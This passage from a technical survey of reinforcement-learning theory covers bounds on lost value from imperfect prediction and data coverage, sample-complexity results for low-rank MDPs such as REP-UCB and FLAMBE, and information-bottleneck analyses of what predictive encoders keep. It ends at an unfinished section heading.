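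Random exploration doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose an episode consists of ten choices between two actions, and the behaviour policy makes each choice with a coin toss. Every sequence of actions then appears in about one episode in 1,024. Suwandi considers an environment in which one sequence succeeds with probability 1/4 and all others with probability 1/2, and a model that is right about every sequence except that one, to which it assigns probability 3/4. The model's excess loss is only 0.0008 bits, but the planner chooses that sequence, which lowers its chance of success by 1/4. The coefficient is 1,024, so the planning bound is above 1 and doesn't usefully limit how much the planner can lose.

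Randomising over whole episodes works better. If the behaviour policy follows a given strategy from start to finish in a tenth of the episodes, that strategy's coefficient is at most 10, however long the episodes last. A designer with a shortlist of strategies can therefore keep their coefficients low by running each one often enough. Collecting more data from the coin-tossing policy would reduce sampling error but leave the coefficient at 1,024.

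Suwandi warns that the theorem doesn't justify measuring coverage over z instead of over histories, even though there are far fewer representations than histories. Suppose the encoder merges two histories into one z, and the behaviour policy met the first nine times as often as the second. The best forecast from z then mostly reflects the first history. An agent that usually meets the second will get bad forecasts, even though its z was common in the data.

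Rare environments make this worse. Suppose the training data mix many environments, the agent's environment accounts for 1% of episodes, and the agent always takes an action that the behaviour policy took 10% of the time. If the observations have already revealed the environment, the agent's situation is up to 1,000 times as common in its own experience as in the data, so the average loss can underweight forecast errors there by the same factor. If nothing has yet distinguished this environment from the others, the factor is only 10. Suwandi proves that the rarity of the environment and the rarity of the action can multiply, even for a predictor that approximates an ideal mixture of all computable environments.

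### Tolerating rare gaps in the data

A single untried action makes the coefficient infinite, even if the agent almost never takes it. Suwandi's second planning theorem therefore replaces the maximum ratio with a probability. Choose a threshold c, and let u be the probability that the agent, at some point in an episode, enters a situation more than c times as likely under its own policy as under the behaviour policy. Then for any policy:

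error in value ≤ u + √((ln 2 / 2) × c × η)

The proof uses an imaginary environment that follows the ideal predictor until the agent enters a poorly covered situation, and the learned model from then on. This environment differs from the ideal one only in the fraction u of episodes that enter such a situation. It differs from the learned model only in well-covered situations, where the argument from the previous bound applies with c in place of κ.

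For example, suppose η = 0.02 and both the best policy and the chosen one stay within a ratio of 2, except for a 3% chance of doing something the data never contained. The error for each policy is at most 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15, so the agent loses at most 0.30. The earlier bound would give no guarantee here. One can choose c freely, but raising it reduces u and increases the square root.

The bound has to include the probability u. If a policy takes an untried action with probability q, and the model predicts a reward of 0 for that action when the true reward is 1, then the error in value is q even though the excess loss is zero.

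*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar result for POMDPs without assuming anything about how the agent learned. If the agent's policy is close to optimal on the training histories, its loss depends mainly on how likely that policy or the best policy is to reach other histories.

Neither result considers whether the gap in the data matters for the decision. For example, an agent probably doesn't need data on walking into walls. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) makes this distinction for an agent that receives forecasts of its next few transitions, but only for some of its actions. The bound on lost value has separate terms for the limited forecast horizon, forecast errors and missing actions. The last term depends on whether the missing information could change the best choice,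 not just on how much is missing.

### Near-ties and clear winners

Because of the square root in Suwandi's bound, reducing the excess loss by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the loss of value by only a factor of 10. A simple example shows that the square root can't be removed in general.

A safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.50, which the model predicts correctly. A risky action gives the same reward with probability 0.45, but the model predicts 0.55. The behaviour policy took the risky action in a tenth of the episodes, so the excess loss is 0.0029 bits. The planner chooses the risky action and loses 0.05 in expected reward, while the bound with κ = 10 is 0.20. If the risky action's true and predicted probabilities both move closer to 0.50, so that the planner loses half as much, the excess loss falls to about a quarter. The loss of value is therefore proportional to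 the square root of the excess loss, and the bound is too large by a constant factor of about 4.

This happens only because the two actions are nearly equally good. Suppose instead that the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, all with coefficients of at most κ, and that every suboptimal policy is worse than the best by at least some gap. If the bound is smaller than the gap, the planner must have chosen a best policy, so imperfect prediction causes no loss. With η = 0.02 and κ = 2, a gap of 0.25 is enough. For smaller gaps, the loss is at most 2 ln 2 × κη divided by the gap, which falls faster than the square-root bound as η shrinks.

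### Approximate information states

Subramanian and colleagues start from the definition of an information state and allow an error in each of its conditions. They call z an approximate information state if the following hold for every history and every action:

- **Reward:** the reward the model predicts from z and the action is within ε of the true expected reward.
- **Latent prediction:** the model's distribution for the next z is within a distance δ of the true distribution given the full history.

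An agent that plans with this model, using only z, then loses at most:

loss of value ≤ 2(ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

Here ρ measures how much the model's value function can change between outcomes, and it depends on the chosen distance. The formula comes from the equation for Q*, where the error at each step is at most the reward error ε, plus γρδ for the error in predicting the next z, plus γ times the error at the following step. Calling the total α gives α = ε + γρδ + γα, and solving for α gives the fraction. As in Suwandi's bound, the factor of 2 appears because the model can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one.

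If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation as defined above, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes:

loss of value ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)²

Both errors can recur at every step, which gives each a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The prediction error has a second factor because each occurrence can affect the agent's entire future return. With ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10, and 99 at γ = 0.99, where the highest possible return is 100. The same prediction error can therefore reduce the return by at most 9% of its highest possible value in the first case, but by up to 99% in the second, where the bound rules out almost nothing. This still improved on an earlier bound by Abel and co-authors for merging states in MDPs, which had the cube of 1/(1 − γ). *Scalable Policy-Based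 RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) improves the bound again by modifying the proof from the 2019 preliminary version of the approximate-information-state paper.

The same guarantee covers observation prediction. If z can be updated exactly and recursively, and the model's forecast of the next observation is within δ, then its forecast of the next z is also within δ, for the same reason as in the exact case. Subramanian and colleagues can therefore use log loss on the next observation, together with the squared error of the reward, as a training objective, which they justify with Pinsker's inequality.

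However, the theorem requires a limit on the error at every history, while training reduces the average error on the data. Suwandi shows that after a history that occurs with probability p in the data, the excess loss over the rest of the episode can be as large as η/p. If η is 0.02 bits and the history occurs in one episode in 50, the excess loss can be as large as 1 bit. It has no limit after histories that never occur in the data.

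Subramanian and colleagues also give a tighter version that replaces ρδ with the largest error in the expected value of the next z. Suppose the model predicts everything about the next room correctly except the wallpaper. This could be a large error in total variation, but it adds no error in the tighter version because the wallpaper doesn't change the agent's expected return. However, calculating this quantity requires the agent to learn a value function first, so it is hard to use as a training loss for the encoder.

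Another option is to replace total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. If a robot's arm will be at 30.0 cm and the model is certain it will be at 30.1 cm, the total variation is at its maximum, the same as if the model had predicted the wrong room. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 cm. With this distance, ρ is the steepest rate at which the value changes with z. The bound is much better for tasks in which small differences in position have small consequences, but not for tasks in which they can have large ones, such as when the arm is next to a cliff edge.

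### How errors build up over a horizon

Suwandi's bound requires the error to be small only on average, but it also requires good coverage of both the best policy and the chosen one. The bound by Subramanian and colleagues needs no coverage condition because it assumes a small error everywhere. To compare how the two bounds accumulate errors, we can apply them under the same assumption. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting, and the model's excess loss is at most 0.0002 bits at every history and action.

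The excess prediction loss over the episode is then at most 0.02 bits under any policy, so no coverage coefficient is needed. Suwandi's argument limits the loss of return to 17 out of a possible 100. The other argument applies Pinsker's inequality at each step separately and gets δ = 0.017. An error at a given step can reduce the return by δ times the number of steps remaining, which adds up to 82 out of 100 over the episode.

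The difference comes from when one takes the square root. Bits add up over the steps, so taking the root once at the end gives a bound on total variation that grows with the square root of the horizon. Taking the root at each step and then adding gives a bound that grows linearly with the horizon. This is an argument for using log loss to measure error over whole episodes. However, unlike an average over episodes, the step-by-step approach can treat the reward separately and ignore errors that don't affect the value.

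Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that a simpler reason adding errors step by step also gives a loose bound is that the total can exceed the largest possible error. The simulation lemma is a standard result that limits how wrong an agent can be about the value of a fixed policy if its model of an MDP is slightly wrong. The usual proof assumes that the model can misplace, say, 1% of the probability at each step, and adds these errors up. After 200 steps the total is 200%, but a model can't misplace more than 100%.

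Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability per step, at least 99% of the overlap remains after each step, so at least about 37% is left after 100 steps. With correct rewards and γ = 0.99, the old bound on the error in value is 99 out of a possible 100, and theirs is about 50.

A two-state example proves that the bound is exact. In the true environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. The model underestimates the policy's value by exactly the amount in the bound. Misplacing 1% of the probability per step has the same effect here as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.98, which halves the effective horizon. The result also covers partially observed tasks if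 the full history is treated as the state. But when an agent uses the model to choose a policy, the bound on the loss is twice the error in value, so in this example the limit goes back up to nearly 100.

### Worst cases and typical cases

All these bounds describe the worst environment and model that fit the assumptions. A small bound guarantees a small loss, but the agent can still do well when the bound is large. Suwandi says that none of his results explains the behaviour of a trained network.

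The bounds also don't distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones, because log loss doesn't. Suppose an encoder discards a wallpaper colour that the agent will see again later, and this adds 1 bit to the excess loss. The planning bound is then above 1, but the agent loses no reward. If the encoder instead discards the colour of the light in the task with the red and green doors, the excess loss may also be 1 bit, but the agent loses half its reward.

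A smaller excess loss does not always mean a better encoder. Suppose the agent sees the wallpaper again in every episode, but the behaviour policy reached the doors in only one episode out of ten. Discarding the wallpaper adds 1 bit to the loss, and discarding the light adds 0.1 bits on average. An encoder with room for only one of these facts will have the lower loss if it keeps the wallpaper, but the agent will then have to guess which door to open.

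The worst cases are worth taking seriously because a planner chooses the policy with the highest predicted return, and therefore tends to choose one whose return the model overestimates. If forecast errors fell at random, most of them would probably affect decisions very little. In the example with ten coin tosses, the model was wrong about one sequence in 1,024, and the planner chose that one. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question. Suwandi suggests measuring how close trained predictors come to the worst case in small artificial environments, where one can calculate the coverage, the excess loss and the value of every policy.

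## Guarantees for learning from finite data

The bounds for imperfect prediction assume an error of a given size. A finite-data guarantee also needs a bound on how much experience makes the error small enough, and a way for the agent to collect that experience. For next-state prediction, much of this theory concerns low-rank Markov decision processes (MDPs). As in any MDP, the agent sees the full state, but the number of possible states can be enormous.

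### Low-rank Markov decision processes

Let s be the current state and s′ the next one. In a low-rank MDP, some encoder φ turns the state and the action together into a vector z = φ(s, a) of d numbers, and some function μ gives each possible next state its own vector of d numbers. The transition probability is the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results:

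P(s′ | s, a) = z · μ(s′)

The number d is the rank. The agent knows neither φ nor μ and has to learn both.

Suppose a robot moves between three rooms, and each new camera image depends only on which room the robot has just entered. Then z can list the probability of entering each room, say 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and μ(s′) can list the probability of seeing image s′ in each room. The rank is 3, however many images the camera can produce.

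If every image also reveals its room, the environment is a block MDP, which is a narrower model. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) constructs environments of rank 2 for which any block MDP needs as many hidden states as there are observations. The entries of z can also be negative, so they need not be probabilities.

Two lines show why such a z is useful for decisions. Let V be any function that assigns a value to each next state:

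E[V(s′) | s, a] = Σ over s′ of (z · μ(s′)) V(s′) = z · w, where w = Σ over s′ of μ(s′) V(s′)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ z · w, if V is the value function of the policy in question

The weights w depend on the policy but z doesn't, so an agent that appends the reward to z can calculate the value of any policy as a weighted sum of d + 1 numbers. A new reward function changes only the appended number and the weights. Agarwal and colleagues prove a version of this result for imperfect models. If the learned model's forecasts are, on average under every policy, within ε of the true distribution in total variation, then for every V between 0 and 1, some weighted sum of the learned z's entries is within ε of the expected next value.

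The conditions in Ni and colleagues' chain don't provide this, since they only concern whether z retains enough information to express Q* in some form. *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021) cites results in which an agent may still need exponentially many samples even if it starts with a representation that makes Q* exactly linear. Next-state prediction in a low-rank MDP makes the values of all policies linear, including the bad ones that the agent has to evaluate while learning.

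### How fast maximum likelihood converges

Maximum likelihood picks, from a set of candidate pairs of φ and μ, the one that gives the recorded next states the highest total log probability, and therefore the lowest log loss. Suppose the set contains |M| candidates, one of which is the truth, and the agent has recorded n transitions. Then with probability at least 1 − δ:

average squared error ≤ constant × ln(|M| / δ) / n

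The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and the average is over the states and actions in the data. With a million candidates and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 18.4. Ignoring the constant, 18,400 transitions give an average squared error of 0.001, or a typical error of about 0.03. With a trillion candidates, the same accuracy requires only 75% more transitions. For infinite sets, such as neural networks with continuous weights, a measure of the set's complexity replaces the number of candidates.

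Log loss has no upper limit, since a model that gives probability 0 to something that then happens has infinite loss. The usual argument that training averages approach true averages therefore fails. Agarwal and colleagues instead adapted results from statistics that bound the error in the probabilities directly. A fitted model can thus be close to the truth in total variation even if its excess log loss on new data is infinite, in which case Suwandi's bound would guarantee nothing.

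This rate applies only to the distribution that produced the data. The rest of the theory is mostly about extending this guarantee to the situations that a good policy would visit.

### REP-UCB step by step

Uehara and colleagues' algorithm, REP-UCB, starts with a policy that acts at random and an empty dataset. It then repeats four steps:

1. **Collect.** The agent follows its current policy and stops at a random time. From the state s where it stopped, it takes a uniformly random action and records the next state s′. It then takes another random action from s′ and records that transition too.
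2. **Fit.** Maximum likelihood on all the transitions so far gives a new encoder and a new μ, which together form a complete model of the environment.
3. **Add a bonus.** Each state and action gets an extra reward of α√(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), capped at 2. The matrix Σ is the sum of zzᵀ over the step's first transitions so far, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix.
4. **Plan.** The agent computes the policy with the highest return in the learned model, counting both the real reward and the bonus. Since the learned model is itself low-rank, it can do this by linear regression on z.

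The bonus is large if z points in a direction that is rare in the data. In the simplest case, where each z is all zeros except for a single 1, the bonus is about α divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has recorded that z. The algorithm outputs a policy chosen at random from all those it computed.

The proof first shows that the bonus makes the learned model optimistic, meaning that every policy's value in the model with the bonus is at least its true value minus an error that shrinks like 1/√n. This holds only on average over starting states. If the true φ were known, one could bound the model's error at each state and action, but here the encoder changes in every round and may never resemble the true one.

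The planner picks the policy with the highest optimistic value, so this value is at least about as high as the true value of the best policy. The chosen policy can therefore fall short of the best one only by as much as the model overestimates it. This overestimate consists of the bonuses and model errors along the chosen policy's path. If it is large, the policy leads the agent to situations that the data barely cover, where it collects the missing data. The planner's tendency to choose overestimated policies therefore guides exploration here, although it is harmful when the data are fixed.

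This process can't go on for long, because the true z has only d directions. The state the agent reaches depends on the previous state and action only through the previous z, so data that cover the d directions at one step also cover the states that follow. Random actions then cover the choices available in those states, which is why the result depends on the number of actions, A.

### The sample complexity, and FLAMBE

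If the total discounted reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, REP-UCB finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of samples of the order of:

d⁴ A² ln(|M| / δ) / (ε² (1 − γ)⁵)

This formula omits some further logarithmic factors and doesn't include the number of states. For the earlier algorithm FLAMBE, Uehara and colleagues give d⁷A⁹ / (ε¹⁰(1 − γ)²²). Halving ε therefore multiplies the data requirement by 4 for REP-UCB and by 1,024 for FLAMBE. With d = 10, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give about 10¹² samples for REP-UCB and 10⁴⁴ for FLAMBE. Both figures are far too high to guide an experiment, but the results show that the requirement grows polynomially and which quantities it depends on.

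FLAMBE and REP-UCB also have different goals. FLAMBE explores without any reward. It fits a model by maximum likelihood, looks for policies that would reach unexplored directions of z, runs them, and refits. The final model is accurate under every policy, so the agent can plan for any later reward function without collecting more data. REP-UCB explores for one reward function, and its theorem guarantees a good policy only for that reward. FLAMBE is therefore closer to learning a representation that serves every task. The comparison is also inexact because Agarwal and colleagues analysed FLAMBE for episodes of fixed length, and Uehara and colleagues converted the result to discounted rewards.

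Several encoders can be exactly right for the same environment, but some make exploration easier than others. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning in Low-rank Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) studies this in a narrower setting where the agent already knows the features of the next state. Its algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each candidate encoder. The algorithm does no worse than a leading algorithm that uses one fixed encoder, and does better if the candidates complement each other well enough.

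### Learning from a fixed dataset

Uehara and colleagues also give an offline algorithm, REP-LCB, for an agent that can't collect its own data. It fits the model once by maximum likelihood, then subtracts the bonus from the reward instead of adding it, and plans. The agent therefore avoids situations that are rare in the data. Compared with any other policy π, it loses at most:

constant × √( d⁴ ω² C ln(|M| / δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ n) )

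Here C measures how well the data cover π. For each direction in the space of the true z, take the average squared size of z along that direction under π and divide it by the same average in the data. C is the largest of these ratios. It is never larger than the corresponding ratio over individual states and actions, and it can be much smaller if many states share a few features. Suwandi warns against measuring coverage over z in general, because one z may stand for histories with different futures. Measuring it this way is safe in a low-rank MDP, where two state-action pairs with the same true z have the same next-state probabilities. But C depends on the true encoder, so nobody can calculate it beforehand.

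Only π needs good coverage. Suwandi's planning bound also requires good coverage of the policy the agent chooses, but subtracting the bonus removes that requirement. However, ω is the inverse of the lowest probability with which the behaviour policy takes any action in any state. If a driver always brakes at red lights, ω is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. If the behaviour policy picks one of four actions at random 10% of the time, ω can be 40, and the data requirement grows with the square of ω.

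### What the assumptions exclude

All of these theorems assume that the candidate set contains the truth. Agarwal and colleagues show that low rank alone can't replace this assumption. Their example has M states with two actions each. One action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward, and which is which varies arbitrarily from state to state. The rank is only 2, but learning which action is good in one state doesn't help the agent in the others, so the knowledge that lets it generalise has to come from the candidate set. For any algorithm that runs for at most M/2 episodes, there is an environment of this kind in which it has at least a 1/8 chance of returning a policy that is worse than the best by 1/8 or more.

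If the low-rank assumption holds only approximately, existing algorithms incur an extra error that more data doesn't remove, according to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Another approach doesn't need a correct model and aims only to match the best policy in a given set. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits a 2021 paper with showing that this is possible if the rank is small. Uehara and colleagues cite the same paper for the number of samples needed, which can be 2ᵈ, or about a million for d = 20.

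The rank can be high for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose each episode has one of ten wallpaper colours, which stays the same throughout. Each state then has ten versions, one per colour, with no transitions between colours. This multiplies the rank by ten and the bound for REP-UCB by 10,000, even if the wallpaper is irrelevant. If the wallpaper instead changes at random at every step, the rank is the same as without wallpaper, because μ can represent the noise. The candidate set still has to include a correct model of that noise.

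Partial observability is harder. The standard trick of treating the whole history as the state fails because two different histories can never lead to the same next history, so the rank is at least the number of possible histories. Guo, Li and colleagues avoid this in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning with Tractable Planning in Low-Rank POMDP* (2023) by assuming that recent observations determine the hidden state. Their algorithm combines maximum likelihood with optimism to learn an encoder of observation sequences. They also adapt it to environments where different beliefs about the hidden state lead to measurably different observations.

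The theorems also assume that training finds the best candidate in the whole set, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Agarwal and colleagues say that their proof can accommodate small optimisation errors. Exploration is probably a larger gap between the theorems and practice. In the online theorems, the agent chooses data to improve its model where it is weak, while many practical agents only add a prediction loss to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Under the same assumptions, the maximum-likelihood rate still applies to whatever data such an agent collects, but the guarantee of a near-optimal policy doesn't.

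### A contrastive version

*Contrastive UCB* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the loop of fitting, bonus and planning but replaces the likelihood with a contrastive loss, a simpler relative of InfoNCE. For each recorded state and action, the algorithm tosses a coin to decide whether to store the true next state, labelled 1, or a decoy from a fixed distribution, labelled 0. The model learns to predict the label from a score, the inner product of z and a vector for the candidate next state. The ideal score is the true transition probability divided by the decoy probability, so multiplying the score by the decoy probability and rescaling recovers the transition model.

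Predicting the label is a maximum-likelihood problem, so the same 1/n rate applies, but with an extra factor of d/C₀², where C₀ is the lowest density of the decoy distribution. The number of episodes needed still grows as 1/ε². In a state space of volume 1, uniformly distributed decoys give the best possible value, C₀ = 1. Practitioners usually take decoys from the agent's own experience, which can make C₀ very small. Lowering C₀ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the error bound by 10,000.

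Qiu and colleagues also assume that the vector for each next state has length at most √d, which limits the density of any transition to √d. With d = 100 and a state space of volume 1, the possible next states after any action must fill at least a tenth of the space. This excludes nearly deterministic environments, which REP-UCB's assumptions allow.

### What recent work relaxes

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, measure computation by how accurately an algorithm has to solve its regression problems. For planning, the best reduction they know of needs an error of about ε²/A²ᴴ in episodes of H steps, which is a trillion times smaller than ε² with four actions and ten steps. They therefore disagree with Uehara and colleagues, who consider planning easy because regression on z is enough. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, Opt-AC, only evaluates its current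 policy and then improves it slightly, for which an error of about ε²/H² is enough. It needs on the order of H⁵d³A²/ε² samples, d times fewer than the best earlier result, while the known lower bound is HdA/ε². Huang and colleagues also show that a class of practical environments is approximately low-rank, and a practical variant of Opt-AC beat the baselines on most of the standard control tasks they tried. The theorem still requires the candidate set to contain the truth.

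*Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* (Modi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that doesn't model next states and assumes that the candidates include the true φ. The algorithm looks for a z from which linear regression can predict the expected next value of every function in a large test set. It therefore doesn't have to model noisy wallpaper, but its sample complexity is much worse, with factors of d¹¹ and A¹⁴ in one version. It also requires that, for each hidden state, some policy can reach that state with reasonable probability.

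*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents that must also satisfy a safety constraint. Over K rounds, the total lost reward and the total constraint violation each grow at most as K^(3/4), so halving the guaranteed average per round takes 16 times as many rounds. With known features the growth is √K, and halving takes only 4 times as many. It is an open question whether an agent that has to learn its features can match this. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues replaced the search over test functions with contrastive next-state prediction, which their theorem doesn't cover.

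## Information-bottleneck analyses: keeping the predictive part of the past

The training objectives considered so far reward accurate forecasts but don't penalize storing information in z. An encoder has zero excess log loss whether it copies the whole history into z or keeps only the few facts that affect the forecast. The information bottleneck adds a penalty for stored information, so the encoder should keep a fact about the past only if it improves the forecast enough to outweigh the penalty. This defines precisely what it means for an encoder to drop noise. It also shows which facts an encoder drops when it can't keep everything, and these may include the one the agent needs.

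### The bottleneck objective

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) starts from the problem of compressing speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and keeps all the words, but it loses the speaker's voice, which matters for some purposes and not others. Rate–distortion theory, the older theory of lossy compression, requires the designer to specify in advance how bad each kind of error is, which people rarely know. Tishby and colleagues instead let a second variable, the target, define what is relevant. The target is the transcript for speech recognition and the speaker's name for speaker identification.

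If x is the input, y the target and z the compressed version of x, the encoder should minimise:

I(z; x) − β I(z; y)

The first term is the number of bits z keeps about the input, and the second is the number of bits it has about the target, multiplied by a constant β. At β = 0 only compression counts, so the encoder maps every input to the same z. As β grows, the encoder keeps finer distinctions between inputs.

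Tishby and colleagues prove that the best encoder satisfies this equation, where N(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

p(z | x) = p(z) / N(x) × exp[ −β KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | z) ) ]

The encoder is therefore more likely to assign an input to a z whose forecast of the target resembles the input's own. If two values of z are equally common, and one's forecast is 1 bit worse than the other's for a given input, then at β = 5 the encoder assigns the input to the worse one 2⁵ = 32 times less often. The KL divergence follows from the objective as the measure of error, so the designer doesn't have to choose it. The equation doesn't give the encoder directly, because p(z) and p(y | z) depend on the encoder, but one can solve it by recalculating each quantity from the others until they stop changing.

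For an agent, the input is the past and the target is the future. Ryabko (2013), in *Unsupervised model-free representation learning*, writes this version as:

I(z; past) − β I(z; future)

Since the encoder computes z from the past, I(z; future) equals I(past; future) minus I(past; future | z). The environment fixes I(past; future), so minimising the objective is the same as minimising:

I(z; past) + β I(past; future | z)

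The second term is the information about the future that the encoder lost. If the future is the next observation, this is the encoder's part of the excess log loss, apart from the conditioning on the action. The bottleneck objective is thus this loss plus a penalty on memory, and storing one more bit is worthwhile if it reduces the loss by more than 1/β bits.

Meng, Luo and Bouchard (2022) say in *Compressed Predictive Information Coding* that these quantities are hard to calculate except for discrete or Gaussian data. Earlier methods for sequences, starting with Creutzig and Sprekeler's in 2008, assumed Gaussian data. Meng and colleagues replace both terms with bounds that a neural network can optimise. In tests on recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and a rat's hippocampus, the learned features forecast the monkey's hand position and the rat's location better than those from other unsupervised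 methods. The recordings were passive, so the learner had no actions to choose.

### Predictive information

The mutual information between past and future limits how much any encoder of the past can capture about the future. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby call this quantity predictive information in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, and show that it is usually a small part of the information an observer takes in.

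If a binary variable starts at random and keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.9, its first value carries 1 bit and each later value adds 0.47 bits, so a record of 100 steps contains about 47 bits. Only the latest value helps to forecast the future, and it provides 0.53 bits about it. This predictive information is about 1% of the total and doesn't grow with the length of the record.

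Let S(T) be the entropy of a record of length T from a process whose statistics don't change over time. For long records, S(T) is a part proportional to T plus a remainder that grows more slowly. The information that the record gives about the next T′ steps is S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′). The proportional parts cancel, leaving only remainders. The fraction of the record's entropy that is information about the future therefore tends to zero as T grows, provided that each step brings some new randomness. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* also shows this result.

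Predictive information can still grow without limit. Bialek and colleagues simulated chains of a billion spins, each pointing up or down and influenced by others. When neighbours alone influenced each other, with a fixed strength, only the last spin helped predict the next one, and the predictive information stayed constant as the observed sequence got longer. When the strength changed every 400,000 spins, earlier spins helped to estimate the current strength, and the predictive information grew logarithmically with the sequence's length. When distant spins also influenced each other, there were many strengths to learn, and the predictive information grew faster, as a power of the length.

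This growth matters for memory because z can't contain more information about the future than it stores about the past. For a coin of unknown bias, a predictively sufficient encoder has to store about half a bit more each time the number of tosses doubles, so any fixed number of bits is eventually too few.

Bialek and colleagues also argue that information about the past is useless to an organism unless it is predictive. Acting takes time, so observations help only to the extent that they provide information about the world at the moment of action. This is a good argument for dropping nonpredictive information, as long as the future includes everything that affects the reward. The earlier task of naming the coin toss on display breaks this condition. The argument also doesn't show that all predictive information is useful, and much of it may not be.

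### When the learner's actions change the future

Bialek and colleagues treat the observer as passive. Still (2009), in *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning*, lets the learner act and chooses the encoder and the policy together. In the notation used here, they should maximise:

I(z, a; future) − λ I(z; h) − μ I(a; h)

The first term measures how much the representation and the action together reveal about the future. The second penalizes memory, and the third penalizes a complicated policy, one whose actions depend on many details of the history. The two penalties are separate because they may reflect different limits. For example, robots that share their internal states over a slow radio link need compact representations, even if each can carry out a complicated policy.

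This objective contains no reward. Still argues that prediction helps with a wide range of tasks, so it is worth studying by itself. The optimal policy favours actions whose results agree with the forecast from z and actions that make the future differ from the average future. Still interprets these preferences as control and exploration, respectively. The policy explores even when it is deterministic, whereas many reinforcement-learning agents explore by adding randomness to their actions.

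As λ approaches zero, the penalty on memory vanishes, and the best encoder merges two histories only if they lead to the same forecast under the policy. This extends causal states to a learner that acts, but the merging now depends on what the learner does. Suppose a policy always turns right at junctions, and the same observations follow a right turn at two of them. Turning left leads to the exit from one and into a pit from the other. The encoder can merge the two junctions without worsening its forecasts under that policy, but an agent that later has a reason to turn left can't tell them apart. Still's objective therefore doesn't remove the need for data on untried actions. It also lets the learner choose which actions the data covers, for reasons that may be unrelated to a later task.

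### An encoder with room for one bit

In next-observation prediction, likelihood alone gives no reason to prefer a compact z over a complete copy of the history. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) found a related problem in generative models that explain each data point through a hidden variable. The standard training objective doesn't favor a model that stores little in that variable over one that stores a lot, or the reverse, if both lie on the same best-possible frontier. A small example shows what happens when memory is penalized or limited.

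Each observation consists of three bits:

- **A** keeps its value at the next step with probability 0.9, and otherwise flips.
- **B** never changes during an episode.
- **N** is a fresh fair coin toss at every step.

A and B start at random values. The agent sees only z. At each step it guesses the next value of A and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. B and N never affect the reward.

The current A provides 0.53 bits about the next observation, B provides 1 bit, and N provides none. An encoder with enough capacity keeps A and B, has zero excess log loss, and lets the agent guess correctly 90% of the time. Dropping N does not worsen prediction, so any penalty on memory, however small, removes it.

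Now suppose z can hold only one bit. Keeping B gains 1 bit of predictive information and keeping A gains 0.53, so the best one-bit encoder for prediction keeps B. The agent then guesses the next A correctly half the time. If the encoder kept A instead, the agent would be right 90% of the time, but the excess log loss would be 1 bit rather than 0.53.

Penalizing stored information has a similar effect to setting a hard limit on it. For β below 1, the encoder keeps nothing. Between 1 and about 1.56, it keeps only B. Above that, it also stores a noisy copy of A, which becomes more accurate as β rises. At β = 2, the best copy is wrong about 5% of the time, and the agent guesses correctly about 86% of the time.

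Forecasting further ahead strengthens the preference for B. Ten steps ahead, today's value of A provides only 0.008 bits of information, while B still provides its full bit.

Adding the reward to the prediction target doesn't help either, because the next observation and the agent's guess already determine the reward. A separate reward loss with its own weight does help. If the agent guesses at random during training, A provides 0.53 bits about the reward and B provides none. Training then favors A if the weight on the reward loss is above 0.88. But if the agent can guess at only one step in ten, the weight has to be above 8.8. Nobody can calculate such thresholds for a real task, so the designer has to find a suitable weight by trial and error.

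Ryabko's method for choosing an encoder without rewards would also select B. It considers encoders with a small number of possible outputs and picks the one whose current output has the most information about its earlier outputs. In this example A scores 0.53, B scores 1 and a constant encoder scores 0, so the method avoids collapse but still loses A. Ryabko shows that in Markov environments, under mild conditions, it is enough to collect data with one policy that takes every action some of the time. The method can therefore find the most predictable features without rewards, but these may not be the ones that matter.

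When capacity is limited, an encoder trained on prediction keeps the information that most reduces uncertainty about the future, not the information that reward most depends on. The earlier example of the wallpaper and the doors showed this for information that is rarely useful. Here the useful bit matters at every step, but the encoder still drops it because it is less reliable. How often this happens in practice depends on whether capacity is scarce. A z of 50 numbers can hold far more than two bits, but noise in the encoder and a short training run can also limit how much it holds.

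### Huszár's objection and the unknown task

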